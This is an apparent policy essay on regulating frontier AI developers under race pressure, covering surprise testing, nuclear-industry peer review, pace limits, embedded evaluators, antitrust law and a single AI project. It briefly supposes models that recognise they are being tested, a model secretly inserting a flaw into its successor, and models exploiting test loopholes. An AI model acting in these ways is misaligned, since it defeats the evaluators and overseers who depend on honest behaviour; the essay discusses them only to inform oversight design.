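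Keeping secret which safety work will be checked helps only if the penalty for skipping it is large enough, as Edward Lazear (2006) shows in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. Suppose there are ten kinds of safety work, each costing a developer $1 million, and a regulator can check two of them. If the regulator announces which two, the developer does those and skips the other eight. If the regulator picks at random and keeps the choice secret, each kind has a 20 percent chance of being checked. With a penalty of $6 million for each kind found skipped, skipping one costs the developer $1.2 million on average, so it does all ten. With a penalty of $4 million, skipping one costs only $0.8 million on average, so it does none, which is worse than if the regulator had announced its choice.

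Race pressure makes this harder because delay adds to the cost of safety work. If each kind of work costs $3 million including the delay, the penalty has to exceed $15 million.

Even surprise inspections may not fully reveal how an organization usually works. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the weeks before and after. Patients admitted during inspections were about 0.12 percentage points less likely to die within 30 days, and much of the difference came from major teaching hospitals. Staff apparently took more care while inspectors were there, then went back to normal.

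Europe's car emissions tests are more encouraging. From 2017, new types of car had to pass a test on ordinary roads as well as in the laboratory. The driving varies from one road test to the next, so a carmaker can't tune a car to a single known cycle. Diesels approved under the later versions of this test emit far less nitrogen oxide on the road than earlier diesels did.

For AI, a regulator could keep some test questions secret, but a model might still recognise that someone is testing it.

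### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other nuclear companies. The team grades how well people run the plant, including on matters that federal rules don't cover. INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public.

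The companies had good reasons to police each other. As Joseph Rees (1994) explains in *Hostages of Each Other*, they believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, and the maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. INPO's grades also affect what plants pay their industry-owned insurer.

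The same arrangement could help with AI companies that can't pay for the damage they cause. In the earlier example, a developer that could pay only $200 million skipped a $10 million precaution because it would have saved just $4 million on average. If five such developers agreed to split the cost of a $1 billion accident equally, the precaution would also save each of the other four an average of $4 million, or $16 million in total, so they would have good reason to insist on it.

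US plants did become more reliable. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. But federal regulators also became stricter, and companies earned more when their plants ran without interruption, so INPO's share of the improvement is uncertain. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught the problem in time.

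Peer pressure may also need a regulator to back it up. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before federal regulators shut it in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no comparable way to punish members that did badly. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that the programme's members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies.

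Nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they lost little by teaching each other to run plants better, but AI developers compete directly. When the nonprofit METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). A developer that won't show this evidence to the public is unlikely to let its rivals' engineers inspect its work.

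### Making speed less valuable

A limit on speed follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to make competing tasks less rewarding. It could protect safety work that the rules leave out, without anyone having to define that work.

Suppose a rule in the five-developer example limits each developer's spending on speed to 0.5, down from 0.714. Each developer then spends 0.25 on each kind of safety work, and its chance of avoiding disaster rises from 0.46 to 0.57. The floor of 0.3 raised that chance only to 0.51.

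The limit also works when the developer values only its total safety work, provided it still divides that work evenly. The floor made that developer drop uncovered work completely. But the example assumes that money not spent on speed goes to safety. A real developer could spend it on marketing or on a kind of progress that the limit doesn't count.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed limits of this kind, in three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek agreements with countries such as China.

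The limits could, for example, restrict the computing power used in training or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei also suggested checkpoints, where a model that reaches a certain ability could not advance until its developer had shown that it was safe in specific ways. He wants companies to use the extra time for better monitoring, alignment research, tests and ways to see inside models, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. AI rules leave out much of this work.

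His November essay turned some of this into proposals for Congress. The most specific would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker.

A wait may delay a developer by less than its full length, because the developer can keep using its older models. Suppose that, compared with unaided work, a company's research is 1.5 times as fast with its old model and would be twice as fast with the new one. During a 90-day wait, the company does the equivalent of 135 days of unaided work instead of 180. The wait delays it by only about 23 days, the time it needs to make up the missing 45 days' work with the new model. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were "too fast" and would still let progress accelerate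 dramatically.

### What has happened since September

OpenAI promised within hours to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and the voluntary White House accord followed later that month. But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) points out that Congress had passed no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

The most concrete change is at Anthropic, which announced in October that the outside evaluator METR had started work with employee-like access (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The staff can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents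 and safety practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them.

METR's heavily redacted report came out three weeks later. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work on it had begun earlier and was separate from the new commitment, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable and would also apply to the embedded evaluators.

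METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The estimate shows how much a company that wants to slow down may have to give up. It doesn't establish whether Amodei's proposals have failed, because it mostly covers the period before his first essay.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the officials that regulators station inside large banks. Those officials work for the government, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. This difference can matter a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their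 readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

Government officials can also become too friendly with the companies they watch. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to banks. Rotating evaluators between companies might help, though each new team would need time to learn how a company works.

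Critics also distrust the motives behind the proposals. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford fixed compliance costs more easily than small ones. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would address much of this objection. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but said Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, which would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

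### Would antitrust law allow a slowdown?

US antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree together to slow down. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output, like factories agreeing to make fewer goods. If the court found that the agreement's only purpose was to restrict output, it would be illegal whatever its safety benefits. If the limit was part of a genuine joint project, such as shared safety research, the court would weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

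A 1978 Supreme Court case involved an argument similar to the one about race pressure. A society of professional engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect the leading companies from new rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

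According to an analysis published by Mondaq, current and former antitrust officials from both parties have said that companies can already cooperate on safety without an exemption. In 2014 the government said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. Sharing information about model faults or attacks could be treated the same way, but agreeing on when to release models or how fast to improve them is much riskier. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance, but it would not bind private companies or states that sued.

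The antitrust objection applies to agreements between competitors, so it doesn't affect most of Amodei's plan. Each company can let in evaluators or delay its own model without consulting anyone. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 90 days, the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a private deal. Antitrust law is therefore a good reason to set limits through legislation rather than abandon them.

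### A model that never leaves the company

A model used only inside a company is a hard test for all these designs, because customers never see it and the law may barely mention it. For example, a developer might train a powerful model, decide not to sell it, and use it to write the training code for its successor.

| Design | Would it reach this model? |
|---|---|
| General duty with a safety case | Yes, if the developer needs approval before internal use |
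| Required planning | Yes, but the developer largely decides what to do |
| Liability despite compliance | Mainly after the model harms someone outside |
| Changing or secret tests | Only if testers can get access to the model |
| Peer review with shared costs | Yes, if developers will let reviewers in |
| Limits on pace | Yes, if the limits cover AI used to build AI |

The safety case has the widest reach. A British oil company must have its case accepted before it operates a platform, whether or not it has sold any oil. An AI law could likewise apply from the first time a developer uses a model. In his November proposals, Amodei asks for part of this, namely risk assessments before developers train advanced models or use them internally.

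Liability would apply if the model attacked another company's computers, but not if it secretly put a flaw in its successor that hadn't yet hurt anyone. A regulator can secretly test a car by buying one, but can't do this with a model that isn't for sale. Testing only the final version before release also comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development.

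A waiting period would directly delay developers from using the new model to build its successor. But it would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which happened during the kind of testing a wait is meant to allow. An exemption for safety work would also need checking, because a developer could apply the label "safety research" to work that makes models more capable.

Most of these designs therefore depend on an outsider being able to see what happens inside the company. Embedded evaluators could make that possible for safety cases, secret tests and waiting periods, but METR can only report what it finds and has no power to stop a developer from using a model.

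## Would a single AI project avoid the problem?

A more drastic option than better rules is to remove competition by having a single organisation, national or international, do all frontier AI development within its reach. This single project could be a government laboratory, a merger of today's companies or a joint venture between countries. It would have less reason to neglect safety than competing developers do. But organisations without direct competitors have also neglected safety, especially when they set their own targets and few outsiders could check their work.

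### What changes without rivals

A single project could go faster by cutting work that customers can't see, such as alignment research, but it would have no rivals to win customers from.

If a single developer replaced the five in the example, its market share would always be 100 percent, so a 1 percent increase in speed would add only 0.2 percent to its payoff, instead of 1 percent. Either kind of safety work would add the same amount, so the developer would spend a third of its budget on each of the three activities. Its chance of avoiding disaster would be 0.64, compared with 0.46 for each of the five rivals without a rule and 0.51 with a floor of 0.3. The floor would not affect the single developer, which would already spend 0.333 on covered work.

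A stricter floor would still displace uncovered work. If the rule required 0.5, the developer would cut that work from 0.333 to 0.25, and its chance of avoiding disaster would rise only to 0.66.

The outcome is less certain if the developer values only its total safety work. It spends two-thirds of its budget on safety, more than twice the 0.286 share that each rival spent, but it doesn't care how it divides the money. An even split gives a 0.64 chance of avoiding disaster. If managers put 0.6 of the budget into tests that impress ministers and only 0.067 into research, the chance falls to 0.53. The single project does worse than the unregulated rivals, which split their safety spending evenly, if less than about 5 percent of its own safety spending goes to uncovered work.

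These figures give the single project the same budget as one rival. If it instead pooled all five budgets and spent a third of the total on speed, that would be 1.67, more than twice what each rival spent on speed. A merger could therefore bring powerful AI sooner even though a larger share of the money went to safety.

### Would two or three developers be enough?

Governments might find it easier to reduce the number of developers than to leave only one, but in the example, most of the benefit comes from removing the last rival.

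| Number of developers | Share of each budget spent on speed | Each developer's chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71 percent | 0.46 |
| 3 | 68 percent | 0.48 |
| 2 | 64 percent | 0.51 |
| 1 | 33 percent | 0.64 |

Two developers still compete for each other's customers, so each spends almost as much on speed as it would with four rivals. Two unregulated developers are also about as safe as five that must meet the floor of 0.3.

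Economists disagree about whether cutting the number of rivals helps if more than one remains. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless.

Polborn's later work with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda suggests the opposite. In their model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), firms divide their resources between safety and the speed that helps them get there first. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed, and the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe rises.

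Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that each firm expects to gain if someone reaches AGI, as long as the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, each firm expects to lose but races anyway. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this is because a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

In an invented example, AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs every firm $50 billion. With two equal firms and a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, each firm's expected winnings are $35 billion and its expected loss is $15 billion. With five equal firms and a 40 percent chance, each firm's expected winnings fall to $12 billion and its expected loss rises to $20 billion. A firm that drops out gives up the $12 billion but still faces most of the $20 billion expected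 loss, because the other four continue.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation a "suicide region", in which firms deploy as fast as possible despite expecting to lose money. In both models, a firm may keep racing even when it would prefer that nobody did.

If there are fewer firms than the critical number, giving each one more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe, because firms spend some of them on safety. With more firms than that, extra resources raise the risk. Dziuda therefore suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. But the critical number depends on what firms expect to win and lose, so it is hard to know whether today's industry is above or below it.

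### A cautious public developer, or a common pace

A government could also leave the private developers in place and enter the race with a cautious project of its own. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this can help because when one developer convincingly commits to going slowly, its rivals slow down too.

It matters how much other developers slow down when one does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three developers that each put half of their computing power into making their AI more capable. They pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one of them almost stops this research, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on it only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent.

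If all three follow the pace that is best for them jointly, the same period takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent. A single owner of all three would have reason to choose that pace, but a government could also impose it by setting one limit for everyone. Much of the benefit of a single project may therefore be available without a merger.

A safety floor achieves much less in this model. If every developer must put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, up from 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. The developers take computing power away from serving customers and do more capabilities research.

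These figures are illustrative, and the 75 percent starting point comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. With a starting point of 25 percent, the common pace still reduces the chance of catastrophe, to about 4 percent, but there is less to gain.

### Would a single developer wait to release its model?

Rivals can also make each other release products too early. The model by Choi and colleagues shows why a single developer might wait when two competing developers would not.

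Suppose a new AI model has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, it earns $100 million a year for two years. If it is unsafe, it causes an accident in its first year, and the developer pays $500 million in damages and withdraws the model. The developer can release the model now or spend the first year on tests that would certainly reveal any problem. The expected profit is $60 million from releasing now and $80 million from waiting, so a single developer waits.

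Suppose two developers have models that are either both safe or both unsafe. If both release in the same year, they split the profits and damages equally. If only one releases in the first year and its model is safe, that developer keeps 80 percent of the market in the second year.

| | The other developer waits | The other developer releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit from waiting | $40 million | $16 million |
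| Expected profit from releasing now | $44 million | $30 million |

Each developer does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release now and make $30 million each. They would have made $40 million each if both had waited.

A single developer waits only because an accident would cost it enough to make waiting worthwhile. If damages were $300 million, it would expect to make $100 million by releasing at once and would skip the year of testing, even without a rival.

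Choi and colleagues calculate the damages that would make a single developer's timing best for society. The developer considers neither the full harm from an accident nor the benefit to its customers. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the developer receives a quarter of the total benefit and should pay a quarter of the harm, which is $500 million for an accident that does $2 billion of harm. A single project that was largely immune from lawsuits would therefore need some other reason to be careful.

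### The space shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, made by Morton Thiokol. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers at NASA and Morton Thiokol first failed to recognise that the joint was faulty, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

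NASA was the only American organisation flying people into space, but its own schedule still put it under pressure. An early plan called for a launch every week. The nine flights in 1985 strained the system, yet that year NASA still projected 24 flights a year by 1990. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that NASA had not provided enough resources to meet its schedule.

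Politicians can check a flight schedule more easily than they can check whether engineering is careful. The night before Challenger's launch, NASA and Thiokol held a teleconference about whether the cold weather made it too dangerous to launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference, and that the team making key decisions during the countdown didn't include one. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the commission also found that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, tended to keep serious problems to itself.

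This resembles displacement, except that the target came from inside the organisation rather than from a law. But Challenger is an imperfect example of a project without rivals, because the shuttle also competed with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites, and politicians wanted its prices to be internationally competitive.

Commercial rivalry can't explain the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, because the shuttle had stopped carrying commercial satellites after Challenger. Foam from the fuel tank hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. Investigators found that managers had been under pressure to launch part of the International Space Station by February 2004, and that NASA had given them a screen saver that counted down to the date.

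*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* connects both accidents to production pressure and to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls "the normalization of deviance". Foam had hit shuttles before without causing a disaster, so people came to see these strikes as normal. A single AI project could make the same mistake with a model that often disobeyed instructions in small ways.

NASA was, however, freer to pause than a company with rivals. It stopped shuttle flights for more than two years after each accident, whereas the known delays at AI developers in 2026 lasted only weeks. A single project might be better at stopping after a disaster than at preventing one, but that would help little if the first disaster were too large to recover from.

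### Nuclear weapons plants that regulated themselves

During the Cold War, a single government agency both told contractors at US nuclear weapons plants what to produce and oversaw radiation safety there. This was first the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Department of Energy. The department argued that the plants were exempt from the main federal law on hazardous waste until a court rejected this in 1984.

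Secrecy made it hard for outsiders to see how much contamination the plants caused. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats in Colorado, which made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. The contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. Cleaning up the weapons plants and laboratories is expected to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Energy Secretary James Watkins admitted in 1989 that his department had treated production and safety as incompatible goals. He ordered that at least 51 percent of the money available for contractors' performance bonuses depend on safety, health and environmental results. Congress had set up an outside safety board in 1988, but the board could only make recommendations.

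The weapons plants had no commercial competitors, but the United States was racing the Soviet Union. They therefore show how badly self-regulation and secrecy can work under pressure from a foreign rival, not what happens without a race. This makes them more relevant to AI, because a national AI project would probably also be secretive and have a foreign rival.

### Do public bodies follow the rules?

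Accidents and scandals are a biased sample because they leave out organisations that worked well. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) provides broader evidence by comparing thousands of public and private facilities in the US subject to the same environmental laws. It covers power plants and hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and water utilities serving at least 10,000 people from 2010 to 2013.

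| Type of violation | How much more common at public facilities |
|---|---|
| Any breach of air pollution rules by a power plant or hospital | 9 percent |
| High-priority breach of air pollution rules by a power plant or hospital | 20 percent |
| Breach of health standards by a water utility | 14 percent |
| Breach of testing and reporting rules by a water utility | 29 percent |

The differences are small in absolute terms. In an average year, about 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke the air pollution rules and about 5 percent had a high-priority violation. Public ownership added roughly one percentage point to each figure.

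The largest gap is in testing and reporting by water utilities. A missed test is usually management's fault, whereas a health violation can result from a polluted river. A single AI project run by a government might likewise neglect work that the rules require, not just work that they leave out.

Konisky and Teodoro argue that public managers find it harder to pay for compliance, because they need political support to raise prices or budgets. Penalties also work less well against public bodies, because a fine takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and the regulator can rarely threaten to close them. In their sample, regulators were about 20 percent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital than a private one for breaking air pollution rules.

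A public body can also ask politicians to change the law. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court when it tried to build the Tellico Dam despite a law protecting endangered species. Congress then exempted the dam. A national AI project with powerful supporters could seek a similar exemption if a regulator tried to delay an important model.

The public providers in the study may serve the places where compliance is hardest, and statistical controls can't remove every such difference. When Konisky and Teodoro included all types of facility covered by the air pollution rules, the difference in violations was no longer statistically significant. Regulators also seemed slightly less likely to take formal action against public water utilities, but that result could easily be due to chance.

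Private water utilities usually have no local competitors either, so the comparison is better evidence about government ownership than about rivalry. It does not show that a privately owned single project would break more rules. Governments can also reduce the problem. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) mentions stronger incentives and more help with compliance as alternatives to privatisation.

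### One Western project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, considers what would happen if Western countries combined their AGI development. Forethought calls it a rough note and finds the overall effect very unclear, but its best guess is that a merger would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power.

A merger would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and governments might control the race between separate companies through regulation, without a merger. A merger would also remove some useful competition, because rivals have reason to look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and sell safer products if customers can recognise them.

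Having several developers also lets outsiders compare them. Gray Swan's tracker showed that one company's model exploited loopholes in tests far less often than other companies' models did, which suggests that those companies could do better. A sole developer could claim that a high rate was unavoidable, and few people outside would know enough to disagree. Outside evaluators could still inspect the project, but they would have no similar organisation to compare it with.

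A single Western project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Combining computing power might give the West a larger lead, and therefore more time to slow down when the risks were greatest. But China might respond by combining its own projects or trying harder to steal Western models. If the West had created the project in order to beat China, its leaders might also find it politically difficult to pause.

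Security involves a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get more help from the government, but it would be a more valuable target. Forethought thinks a government could also provide or require strong security at several companies.

Power is harder to divide once one organisation controls the most capable models. A small group could use them to take over a government, or secretly train them to be loyal to its members, and there would be fewer independent experts to notice. Forethought suggests limiting the project to pretraining and safety tests and making it share models with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. But a powerful project might later ignore such limits, whereas competing companies check each other without anyone's permission.

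An international project could reduce competition further if the United States and China both joined, but its members would still have a rival if any major AI power stayed out. If every major AI power joined, there would be no comparable outside project, so independent inspectors would matter even more. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores projects run by several governments, though it describes most of the work as unfinished.

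### Regulated rivals and a single project compared

Removing rivals does not reduce all four effects. In the earlier example of a safety breakthrough, the single developer with no limit on its capabilities gave up the whole safety gain, while the five rivals kept it because they were already at their limit. Rivals that can still speed up may lose part of the gain. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, they lose 26 to 34 percent of the benefit of more productive safety research by going faster.

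The table assumes that the rivals have to meet a common safety floor and that the single project has to meet the same one.

| Effect | Regulated rivals | Single project |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Likely if the floor requires much more covered work and budgets are tight | Less likely under a mild floor, but a strict floor or the project's own targets could still cause it |
| Ceiling effect | Possible, though reputation or liability may lead some developers to do more than the minimum | Possible, with no more careful developer to show that the minimum is too low |
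| Risk compensation | Smaller if developers are already going as fast as they can | Potentially larger, because a project that was holding back has room to speed up |
| Harder competition on whatever the rule leaves free | Possible, but nobody has shown that AI rules have caused it | Gone between companies, but possible between teams or with foreign projects |
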